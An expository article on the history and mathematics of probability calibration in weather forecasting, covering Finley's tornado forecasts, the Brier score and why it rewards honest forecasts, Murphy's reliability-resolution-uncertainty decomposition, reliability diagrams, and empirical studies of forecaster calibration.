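# Origins of probability calibration in weather forecasting: Brier, Murphy and reliability diagrams

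## Brier's 1950 score and the problem it solved

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they use. Meteorologists usually call this property reliability, and they call checking forecasts against what happened verification. Weather forecasting suits the idea well because a forecaster can issue a probability every day and look at the rain gauge the next. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau set out a score for such forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), and the score came into general use. Allan Murphy later split it into parts, and he and the decision theorist Robert Winkler tested working forecasters. People who write about forecasting in other fields, including artificial intelligence,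 now treat weather forecasters as an example to follow.

The definition applies to groups of forecasts. A single dry day doesn't show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong, because the forecast allows for three dry days in ten. One day can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100%. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to that time, contrasts the single forecast with the case of a judge who assigns a probability of 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements. If only 25 of them turn out to be true, something is clearly wrong with the judge's probabilities.

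A week of weather can't establish that a forecaster is calibrated, because results from small samples vary too much by chance. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten separate days, it will rain on exactly five of them about one time in ten, and on exactly nine about as often. Over 1,000 such days, the number of wet days will seldom differ from 700 by more than 30.

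### Finley's tornadoes

Early weather services mostly issued forecasts without probabilities, and the obvious way to check them was to count how many came true. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, showed by accident how badly this can mislead. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the episode. From March to May 1884, Finley judged twice a day whether conditions were favorable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct.

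Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, so nearly all his correct forecasts were of no tornado.

Finley's forecasts still showed some skill, which the percentage of correct forecasts does not reveal. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and less than 1% of his other forecasts, a large difference for 1884.

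Gilbert and two others proposed better measures within six months. Gilbert took the 28 hits and subtracted the roughly two that random guessing would have produced. He then divided by the number of cases in which a tornado was either forecast or seen, reduced by the same amount, which gave Finley a score of 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce treated Finley's table as a mix of forecasts from an infallible forecaster and a random one, and calculated the infallible forecaster's share as 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used a third method and got 0.142. All three had seen what was wrong with the raw percentage, but they had no common scale to replace it. Murphy found that meteorologists were still using these measures more than a century later, often after rediscovering them.

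### Putting a number on doubt

Finley's categories gave him no way to say that a tornado was unlikely but much more likely than usual. Other forecasters had tried to express such uncertainty. Murphy (1998), in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts*, traced odds and probabilities in weather forecasts back more than 200 years, though historians had long credited W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty.

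In 1906 Cooke proposed that every prediction carry a figure for the weight the forecaster attached to it. A 5 meant "almost certain to be verified", a 4 meant normal probability and a 3 meant doubtful. He then checked 1,951 of his own predictions. As Lichtenstein and colleagues report the results, 98.5% of the fives came true, 93.8% of the fours and 78.7% of the threes. So Cooke could tell his safer predictions from his riskier ones. Whether he was calibrated is a question his figures can't answer, because a weight of 3 is not a probability and there is nothing to compare the 78.7% with. (A reader who took "doubtful" to mean a coin toss would have been well off the mark.)

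Cleve Hallenbeck made percentage forecasts of rain in 1920. According to Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, the Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, issued them for the Pecos Valley. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks thinks that Hallenbeck's may be the first description of recognizably modern probability forecasts, which attach a number to a clearly defined event. The Bureau did not issue rain probabilities nationwide until 1965.

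### Hedging

Brier cited both Cooke and Hallenbeck and said he would not repeat the arguments for the usefulness of numerical probabilities. He wrote instead about how scoring affects forecasters.

Brier wrote that verification had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. Any scale that an office did adopt gave its forecasters a reason to study it, because working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather. A forecaster may then put down something other than what they expect, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system". Under Finley's percentage, for example, a forecaster who puts the chance of a tornado at 20% can expect to score best by forecasting no tornado every time, so the public never hears about the 20%.

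Brier required that a verification scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He doubted that any scheme could do this in general, but thought that one could for forecasts stated as probabilities.

### The formula

Suppose that on each of n occasions the weather can fall into one of r classes, such as rain, snow or dry, which don't overlap and leave nothing out. On occasion i the forecaster gives class j the probability fᵢⱼ, and the probabilities for one occasion add up to 1. Let Eᵢⱼ be 1 if the weather fell into class j and 0 if it did not. Brier's score is

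P = (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Brier's score squares the gap between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then adds the squares for each occasion and averages the sums over all occasions. A forecaster who gives rain 0.2, snow 0.5 and dry 0.3 on a day when it snows gets 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38 for that day. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who always gives probability 1 to what then happens to 2 for one who always gives it to something that does not.

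With only two classes, rain and no rain, the formula counts everything twice, since a forecaster who is 0.3 too low on rain is 0.3 too high on no rain. Most later users drop the second half and keep

(1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the chance of rain and oᵢ is 1 for rain and 0 for none. This one-event form runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly half of Brier's. *Brier Score*, a tutorial for a verification software package, gives it in this form and calls it the most common measure for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. Figures below are in the one-event form unless they are marked as Brier's.

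### Why honesty pays

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is p and who is free to state any number f. With probability p it rains and the penalty is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it stays dry and the penalty is f². The expected penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term, p(1 − p), does not contain f, so the forecast cannot change it. The first term is zero when f = p and positive otherwise. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Stating a higher or lower one increases the expected penalty by the square of the difference. If p is 0.3, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21. Saying 40% raises it to 0.22, and saying "no rain" raises it to 0.30.

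Wayne Sangster of the National Weather Service was once asked "Why square anything?" and published his reply in *Why the Brier Score Is a "Proper" Scoring System* (Sangster, 1986). Without squaring, the gap between forecast and outcome would encourage hedging, even though it looks like the more natural penalty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and forecasts f, the expected gap is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. This is a straight line in f, so its lowest point is at one of its ends. A forecaster who believes 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 30% and 0.30 for forecasting 0. Forecasters who wanted the lowest expected penalty would therefore forecast only 0 and 100%.

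Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they believe. Brier's paper contains neither the word nor the short proof above, but *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) credits him with already recognizing that the property matters because a forecaster's probability should not depend on the reward scheme. The proof assumes that the forecaster wants only a low average score, so it does not apply to one who also wants to avoid complaints after a missed storm.

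Sangster did the same calculation using forecast records. If a forecaster gave rain a probability of f on M occasions, and it rained on R of them, the total penalty for those forecasts is Mf² + R(1 − 2f). This is smallest when f = R/M, the observed frequency of rain on those occasions. The score therefore gives forecasters an incentive to be calibrated as well as honest.

He also warned that forecasters could make the frequencies match by giving dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has given 40% on twelve days and it has rained on only three. On the next three days rain is certain, but the forecaster says 40% again. The group now has six wet days out of fifteen, exactly 40%, so the forecasts appear perfectly calibrated. But the dishonest forecasts make the Brier score worse, because each of those three days scores 0.36 instead of the 0 that a forecast of 100% would have received.

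### Ten days of rain forecasts

Brier illustrated the formula with ten actual forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. They scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern scale for two outcomes. The forecasts below fit the terms of his printed sum and give the same total.

| Day | Forecast chance of rain | Rain? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 2 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
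| 3 | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| 4 | 40% | yes | 0.36 |
| 5 | 20% | no | 0.04 |
| 6 to 9 | 0% | no | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | no | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.95, and a tenth of that is 0.095. Days 1 and 4 account for nearly all of it.

Brier compared the score of 0.095 with the best that a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another could achieve. That forecaster should give the same probability every day, equal to the actual frequency of rain, here 30%. This scores 0.42 on Brier's scale, or 0.21 when halved, which is more than twice the penalty. Nobody knows the frequency for a period in advance, so in practice the probability would come from climate records, which is why meteorologists call this baseline climatology. If the records had suggested 20%, the score would have been 0.44, or 0.22. Brier drew attention to the small gap between the two scores, which a forecaster can gain by knowing that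 the coming ten days will be wetter than usual, even without knowing which days will be wet.

Someone who said "no rain" with certainty every day would have been right on seven days out of ten but scored 0.30, worse than either constant. Brier wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

Finley's table is a good test of that remark. If his forecasts are read as probabilities of 1 and 0, his 95 errors in 2,803 give a Brier score of 0.034. That is still worse than the 0.018 scored by a constant forecast of the tornado base rate, 1.8%, which requires no weather map. If he had instead said 28% wherever he said "favorable" and 0.85% everywhere else, which are the frequencies that followed, he would have scored 0.015 and beaten the base rate. The base rate and these percentages all rely on hindsight, so the margin shouldn't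 be taken too seriously. But both versions of his forecasts use the same maps and judgment, so he lost to the base rate because he stated his forecasts as certainties.

### A forecaster who said too much

Brier also compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies, which Cooke could not do. He sorted a longer series of 85 rain forecasts into five groups, with these results in ascending order:

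| Forecast chance of rain | Share of cases with rain |
|---|---|
| 0 to 19% | 7% |
| 20 to 39% | 10% |
| 40 to 59% | 29% |
| 60 to 79% | 40% |
| 80 to 100% | 50% |

Rain became more frequent as the stated chance rose, so the forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones. But in every group above the lowest, it rained less often than the bottom of the group's range. When the forecaster was almost certain of rain, it rained half the time. Meteorologists call this over-forecasting, meaning that the probabilities are too high across the scale. With 85 forecasts in five groups, an average of 17 per group, any one of these percentages could be off by ten points through luck. It is harder to explain by luck why four groups missed in the same direction, and Brier concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust the scale.

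A section of the Weather Bureau had been using the score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed most of the early criticism of it either to misunderstanding or to forecasters' disillusionment when they found how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

Brier warned that even if the forecaster did adjust, and the probability for every group matched the observed frequency, this would not show how useful the forecasts were. One would also have to know how often the forecaster used each probability, since the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 and 100%. Stallard later gave the extreme case of a forecaster who states the climatological average every day, which will match the observed frequency very well but serve very little purpose. In the ten-day example, the constant 30% is perfectly calibrated, but its score is more than twice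 as bad as that of the forecaster who took risks. Brier's score combines in one number the match between probabilities and frequencies and the forecaster's success in moving away from the average. In 1958 Frederick Sanders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a way to split the score into parts, which Stallard applied to rain forecasts in Philadelphia. Murphy published a new, three-part split in 1973.

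## Murphy's 1973 decomposition: reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In *On Subjective Probability Forecasting*, Frederick Sanders (1963) split the Brier score according to two tasks a forecaster performs. The forecaster sorts the days into groups, from the least to the most likely to bring rain, and assigns each group a probability. Someone can do one task well and the other badly. Brier's over-forecaster, for instance, sorted the days fairly well but chose probabilities that were mostly too high.

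### Sanders's two terms

Suppose a forecaster makes n forecasts and uses only a limited set of probabilities, such as 0, 10%, 20% and so on. The days that receive the same probability form a group, and k is the number of the group. Then

- fₖ is the probability the forecaster gives to the days in group k,
- nₖ is the number of days in the group,
- ōₖ is the share of those days on which it rains,
- ō is the share of all n days on which it rains, the base rate.

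The average penalty within a group splits in the same way as the expected penalty in the proof that honesty pays, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief:

ōₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − ōₖ)fₖ² = (fₖ − ōₖ)² + ōₖ(1 − ōₖ)

Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its number of days, gives Sanders's result:

Brier score = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² + (1/n) Σₖ nₖōₖ(1 − ōₖ)

The first term measures the labeling. It is zero if every label equals the frequency of rain in its group. The second term measures the sorting. It is zero if every group is entirely wet or entirely dry, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if every group is half wet and half dry. The forecaster affects this term by deciding which days go into which group, although, as the psychologist Yates (1982) pointed out in *External Correspondence*, it looks as if it were outside the forecaster's control because it contains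 only outcomes.

Sanders tried the method on a large number of short-range forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even inexperienced forecasters showed skill, except with events that happened very rarely or nearly always. Skill was roughly twice as high for conditions over 24 hours as for conditions at a particular instant. The average forecast of two or more people with similar experience was also better than that of the most skilled individual.

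### Murphy's third term

Sanders's second term depends on the climate as well as on the forecaster. Where it rains on 2% of days, someone who forecasts 2% every day gets a sorting term of about 0.02. Where it rains on half the days, a constant forecast of 50% shows no more skill but gets 0.25. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) separates the climate's influence from the forecaster's.

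The derivation needs only one fact, that the group frequencies, weighted by the number of days, average out to the base rate ō. Sanders's second term is therefore

(1/n) Σₖ nₖōₖ(1 − ōₖ) = ō − (1/n) Σₖ nₖōₖ²

The same fact gives the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate:

(1/n) Σₖ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² = (1/n) Σₖ nₖōₖ² − ō²

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

(1/n) Σₖ nₖōₖ(1 − ōₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

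Putting this into Sanders's formula produces Murphy's:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

reliability = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

resolution = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Murphy's 1972 decompositions had two terms, as Sanders's did. His 1973 decomposition keeps their measure of reliability, replaces their measure of resolution, and gives uncertainty its own term. Sanders had used "resolution" for his second term, which a forecaster wants to be small, but Murphy subtracts his resolution term, so a forecaster wants it to be large. Murphy's reliability term measures how far forecast probabilities are from observed frequencies, so a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of 0.

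Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate every day. Yates used two imaginary doctors, who judge whether patients have a disease, to show why it needs a separate term. Doctor A has a better score than doctor B, 0.13 against 0.23, but A did worse than someone giving the base rate would have, and B did slightly better. Only 10% of A's patients have the disease, so giving each of them a 10% chance would have scored 0.09. Of B's patients, 45% have it, so giving each of them a 45% chance would have scored 0.2475.

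### Four forecasters and a hundred days

Take 100 days with rain on 30 of them. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whoever is forecasting.

Forecaster A says 30% every day, so all the days fall into one group. The forecast matches that group's observed frequency, which is also the base rate. Reliability and resolution are therefore both 0, and the score equals the uncertainty, 0.21.

Forecaster B gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 days, of which 6 are wet, and a 60% chance on the other 40, of which 24 are wet. Both probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the reliability term is again 0. The first group's frequency is 0.2 below the base rate of 0.3 and the second's is 0.3 above it, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. Subtracting this from the uncertainty gives a Brier score of 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

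Forecaster C sorts the days as B does but forecasts 0% and 90%, so the resolution is still 0.06. The forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by 0.1 and 0.3, so reliability is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.042, and the score is 0.192.

Forecaster D says 0% on every wet day and 100% on every dry one. All days with the same forecast have the same outcome, so D has the highest possible resolution, 0.21. Each forecast is also as far as possible from the observed frequency, so the reliability term and the Brier score are both 1.

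| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill relative to the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B: 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| C: 0% or 90% | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.192 | 0.09 |
| D: always exactly wrong | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | −3.76 |

The last column follows Sanders, who divided the difference between the forecaster's score and the climatological forecast's score by the climatological score. In Murphy's terms this is (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the base rate gets 0. Even 0 is hard to reach, because the base rate in the formula is the one that actually occurred. When Yates asked 38 people at two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games, only nine scored better than a constant forecast of the frequency with which home teams won.

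C is miscalibrated but still scores better than A, who is perfectly calibrated. If C said 100% instead of 90%, however, C's reliability term would rise to 0.07, exceeding the resolution term, and the score would rise to 0.22, slightly worse than A's.

Relabeling forecasts can correct poor reliability but not poor resolution. Changing C's labels to 10% and 60% makes C's forecasts the same as B's, and swapping D's labels makes D's forecasts perfect. A has only one group, and its label is already right, so A can improve only by learning to distinguish days when the event is more likely from days when it is less likely.

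### Calibration without knowledge

A's record shows how little calibration requires. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives a version that needs no climate records. A forecaster counts r wet days in the first n days and gives the next day a (r + 1)/(n + 2) chance of rain. If the frequency of rain settles down in the long run, the forecasts settle at the same value, so the forecaster becomes calibrated using only these counts.

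Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, removed even the condition that the frequency settles down. They treated forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather. Nature can make any fixed forecasting rule badly calibrated by making it rain whenever the rule gives less than 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who may choose partly at random can, without using any meteorology, bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence Nature has picked.

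Calibration is also a poor target for forecasters because they can game it, as the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985. Sangster's forecaster did so by giving 40% on days when rain was certain. If an employer judged B only on reliability, B would lose nothing by saying 30% every day like A, and might do slightly better, since the frequency in one large group varies less by chance than the frequencies in two smaller ones. Under the Brier score, the same change would worsen B's result by 0.06. A proper score removes the incentive to withhold information because forecasters who know more expect to score better if their forecasts reflect it.

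Foster and Hart (2023) conclude in *Calibeating* that expertise should be judged by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. They locate expertise in how a forecaster sorts days into groups. Suppose rain nearly always lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who notices this can put days that follow a first wet day in one group and days that follow a second in another. If the pattern holds nine times out of ten, Sanders's sorting term for each group is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, well below the 0.25 of a group that is half wet and half dry. But if rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, nobody can get below 0.25 in the long run, so even an excellent forecaster may have a poor score.

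Calibration is still useful, and Dawid described a test of it that is harder to pass without knowledge. The test can use any set of days, not only those with a given forecast, as long as each day is chosen beforehand from information available at the time. One such set is all days that follow a wet day. If rain is more common after rain, the forecaster who merely counts will fail because the average forecast for these days will be too low.

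Dawid also found a difficulty with relabeling. A forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. No record of past errors therefore gives them a reason to adjust their labels. Dawid thought that a forecaster with a bad record should adjust them anyway, and he took the theorem as a reason to doubt that rationality requires only consistency. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that nobody could write down the complete set of beliefs that the theorem assumes. Dawid's conclusion seems more useful to working forecasters, since they don't claim to have such a set.

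Turning C into B by relabeling requires hindsight, because C learns only at the end that it rained on 60% of the 90% days. Foster and Hart showed that a simple running correction works without hindsight. Whenever C would have said 90%, C instead gives the frequency of rain on the earlier days when C would have said 90%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least C's original reliability term, whatever the weather does.

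### Yates's objection

Yates thought that psychologists had become preoccupied with calibration and neglected the other qualities of a forecast. He noted that Lichtenstein and colleagues had devoted a whole review to calibration and barely mentioned the others. He suspected that part of the reason was aesthetic, because it feels right when prices rise on 70% of the occasions when an analyst gives a 70% chance of a rise.

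Yates compared that analyst with a second one who also uses only 20% and 70%. Prices always rise when the second analyst says 20% and never rise when he says 70%. Yates argued that a smart investor should prefer the second analyst and could make a fortune by doing the opposite of what his forecasts suggest.

The investor can do this only after seeing enough of the record to know that the labels are backwards. Someone who hears the second analyst for the first time and believes him will lose money. The Brier score also uses the forecasts as stated, so he gets 0.64 for each 20% forecast and 0.49 for each 70% forecast, worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%. So resolution measures how much a listener could learn from the forecasts with the help of past records, while calibration determines whether listeners without records, such as most of a radio audience, can use the forecasts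 as stated.

Yates's better evidence came from Sanders's 1973 summary of years of weather forecasting experiments, in which mislabeling accounted for a much smaller share of the Brier score than imperfect sorting. Sanders judged that eliminating mislabeling would not have improved skill much. Forecasts for four days ahead were worse than those for one day ahead mainly because forecasters were less able to tell wet days from dry ones.

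A training experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Yates also discussed, gives similar evidence. They gave people feedback on the components of their scores, mostly for general-knowledge questions. Reliability generally improved and resolution stayed about the same. This isn't conclusive, because the participants seem to have received little or no explanation of what the resolution figure meant. But it is what one would expect if feedback can correct how people use numbers without teaching them about the subject.

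### Grouped forecasts and small samples

Murphy's formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are the same. When forecasters use many different values, or computer models can produce any value, too few days share the same forecast, so analysts usually group nearby forecasts and use their average as the forecast for the whole group. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score.

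Suppose that on 30 of B's 60 drier days B said 0% and it never rained, and on the other 30 B said 20% and it rained on 6. An analyst who combines these two sets of days finds an average forecast of 10%, a frequency of 10%, and the same total of 0.15 as before. But the true score is 0.144, because B knew something about which of those days would be wet. Stephenson and colleagues account for the difference by adding the variance of the forecasts within the groups (here 0.006) and subtracting twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within the groups (here 0.012).

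Stephenson and colleagues took 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, which had a Brier score of 0.19. When they sorted the forecasts into only a few groups, the usual three terms added up to as much as 25% more than that score. Reliability and resolution both changed with the number of groups, so a published figure for either means little unless the author says how they grouped the forecasts. Stephenson and colleagues suggest counting the two extra terms that make up the difference as part of resolution, which makes resolution much less sensitive to the grouping.

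Using many narrow groups causes a different problem because it can exaggerate resolution. Brier's ten-day example contains seven different probabilities, and every group is entirely wet or entirely dry. Murphy's formula therefore gives the forecaster a perfect resolution of 0.21 and attributes the whole score of 0.095 to miscalibrated probabilities. This result is not credible, because six of the seven groups contain a single day, which is always entirely wet or entirely dry.

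Small samples make good forecasters look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days, chance alone produces an average reliability term of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.021 for that group. With 1,000 days, the average falls to 0.00021. Small samples also inflate resolution, because even groups of days formed at random differ a little in how often it rains.

### A shorter derivation and a general proof

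Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, replaced it with a comparison of the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, the same forecasts with their probabilities corrected to match observed frequencies, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is the original score minus the corrected score. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the corrected score. Uncertainty is the base-rate score.

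The earlier scores of forecasters A, B and C can be used to calculate the three terms. If C issued the forecasts, B's are the corrected version and A's are the base rate. Reliability is C's score minus B's, or 0.192 − 0.15 = 0.042. Resolution is A's score minus B's, or 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. Uncertainty is A's score, 0.21.

Because the method only subtracts scores, it also works with other ways of correcting the labels and with a more demanding baseline than the base rate. Siegert tried such a baseline on forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear trend, using a related score for temperatures. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees against the long-term record and 0.043 degrees against a baseline that also used the previous summer's temperature, so including that temperature removed nearly half the apparent resolution.

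Jochen Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts. A score is strictly proper if only the honest forecast has the best expected result. Uncertainty is the expected score of the base rate. Resolution is the average distance between the base rate and the group frequencies, and reliability is the average distance between the group frequencies and the forecasts. Each score has its own measure of distance, and the Brier score uses the squared difference. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had found a similar result for yes-or-no events in 1982, though few atmospheric scientists seem to have known of it. Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes.

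He also proved that if one forecaster's statements are enough to reproduce another's, with random noise added where necessary, the first forecaster has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. For example, anyone who hears B's forecasts can reproduce A's by always saying 30%, but nobody can reproduce B's from A's. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* adapts the decomposition to forecasting contests with questions on mixed topics. Siegert points out that the Brier score still has a practical advantage, because its reliability and resolution terms are averages of squared distances visible on a reliability diagram.

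## Reliability diagrams and the record of weather forecasters

A reliability diagram plots how often an event happened against the probability that a forecaster gave it. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how to draw one:

1. Collect many forecasts with known outcomes.
2. Group the forecasts that state the same probability, or nearly the same, such as everything from 60 to 69%.
3. For each group, calculate the average forecast and the share of cases in which the event happened.
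4. Plot one point per group, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal, where the forecast probability equals the observed frequency. In the hundred-day example, forecaster A said 30% every day and has a single point, which is on the diagonal. B's points, at 10% and 60%, are on it too. It rained on 10% of the days when C said 0% and on 60% of the days when C said 90%, so C's first point is above the diagonal and the second is below it.

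C is overconfident. The low forecasts are too low and the high ones too high, so a line through the points is flatter than the diagonal. Over-forecasting puts the points below the diagonal across the scale, as in Brier's series of 85 forecasts. If a forecaster has no resolution, it rains equally often whatever the forecast, so the points lie along a horizontal line at the base rate. With perfect resolution, every point is at the very top or bottom of the diagram, as Yates illustrates.

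### The halfway line

A point's vertical distance from the diagonal, squared, is its group's contribution to Murphy's reliability term before weighting. Its squared distance from the base-rate line is the contribution to resolution. In 1986 Hsu and Murphy published a version of the diagram, the attributes diagram, with a further line halfway between the two. A group improves on the base rate if

(ōₖ − ō)² > (fₖ − ōₖ)²

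which means that the observed frequency is closer to the forecast than to the base rate. For forecasts above the base rate, the point must therefore be above the halfway line. For forecasts below the base rate, it must be below the line.

The base rate in C's record is 30%, so the halfway line is at 60% for a forecast of 90%. C's point is also at 60%, so those 40 days add nothing to C's skill. For a forecast of 0%, the line is at 15% and C's point is at 10%, which is on the useful side. All of C's small advantage over the base rate therefore comes from the drier days.

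### The number of forecasts behind each point

A point based on a handful of forecasts may be far from the diagonal through luck. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, allow for this by drawing a band around the diagonal that should contain a perfectly calibrated forecaster's point 99% of the time. For N forecasts of probability f, the band is

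f ± 2.576 √(f(1 − f)/N)

At a forecast of 50%, it extends about 20 percentage points either way with 40 forecasts and 4 points with 1,000.

The counts also show how often the forecaster used each probability, which Brier thought necessary for judging how useful the forecasts were. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) therefore includes a small bar chart of the counts inside each diagram and leaves out points based on fewer than ten forecasts.

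### From Salt Lake City to a national record

In 1951 a researcher named Williams asked eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City to give each 12-hour precipitation forecast a probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the probabilities in the 1,095 forecasts were too high over most of the scale. They suggest that this may have been a natural form of hedging, since people complain more about being caught in the rain without an umbrella than about carrying one on a dry day.

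Sanders's 12,635 forecasts from 1958 were better calibrated, though they covered wind, cloud, temperature and thunderstorms as well as rain. Root's 4,138 precipitation forecasts, published in 1962, were overconfident at both ends. It rained more often than the low forecasts implied and less often than the high ones implied.

The Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, after several years of experiments. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports some initial resistance from both forecasters and the public. The official probability of precipitation is the chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a point during the stated period, averaged over the points in the forecast area. Forecasters generally assume that the chance is the same everywhere in the area, and observers usually check the forecast against a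 single official rain gauge.

The 0.01-inch threshold made a large difference when Winkler and Murphy analyzed a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, in 1968. It was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace, an amount below that threshold, as precipitation, so Winkler and Murphy checked 3,174 six-hour forecasts and 2,936 twelve-hour forecasts both ways. The six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted and too high if they did not. The twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces did not count and too low if they did.

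The Weather Bureau then collected forecasts from sites across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted a quarter of them, using more than 16,800 forecasts for each curve, and found the rest very similar. For the period immediately after the forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.03. For the third period ahead, the average difference was 0.05. The third curve looks worse than that average suggests because its upper points represent few forecasts, as forecasters seldom gave high probabilities so far ahead.

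Murphy told Lichtenstein and colleagues in 1976 that these figures represented current forecasters better than the earlier studies did. He credited the forecasters' years of practice with probabilities and their having made these forecasts as part of their regular work. Some of the earlier forecasts came from experiments or concerned events for which forecasters did not usually give probabilities. His explanation is reasonable, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of practice because the places, years and forecasters also differed.

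### Murphy and Winkler's experiments

Between August 1972 and March 1973, Murphy and Winkler ran three experiments at four National Weather Service offices, with experienced forecasters working their ordinary shifts. At Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle, Washington, 15 forecasters gave rain probabilities after studying everything except the computer guidance, then again after seeing it.

Lichtenstein and colleagues pooled all 7,188 forecasts and found that they were too high. That total counts each occasion twice, and the forecasters had moved only about a fifth of the way toward the computer's figure, so it amounts to about 3,600 forecasts with small revisions. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, give these results for Great Falls after the forecasters had seen the guidance:

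| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Share followed by precipitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 398 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 952 | 1.9% |
| 20% | 526 | 9.7% |
| 30% | 271 | 23.3% |
| 40% | 149 | 24.8% |
| 50% | 172 | 48.8% |
| 60% | 110 | 40.9% |
| 70% | 21 | 47.6% |
| 80% | 16 | 43.8% |

Another 31 forecasts were of 2%, 5% or 90%. Overall, the average forecast was 20%, but precipitation followed only 12% of the time. The forecasters' distinctions above 50% meant little. Rain or snow was no more likely after they said 80% than after they said 50%, though few forecasts were that high.

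The 10% and 20% forecasts fall on opposite sides of the halfway line. Precipitation followed 1.9% of the 10% forecasts, which is closer to 10% than to the base rate of 12%, so these forecasts added skill despite being much too high. It followed 9.7% of the 526 forecasts of 20%, which is closer to the base rate, so a forecast of 12% on those occasions would have scored better.

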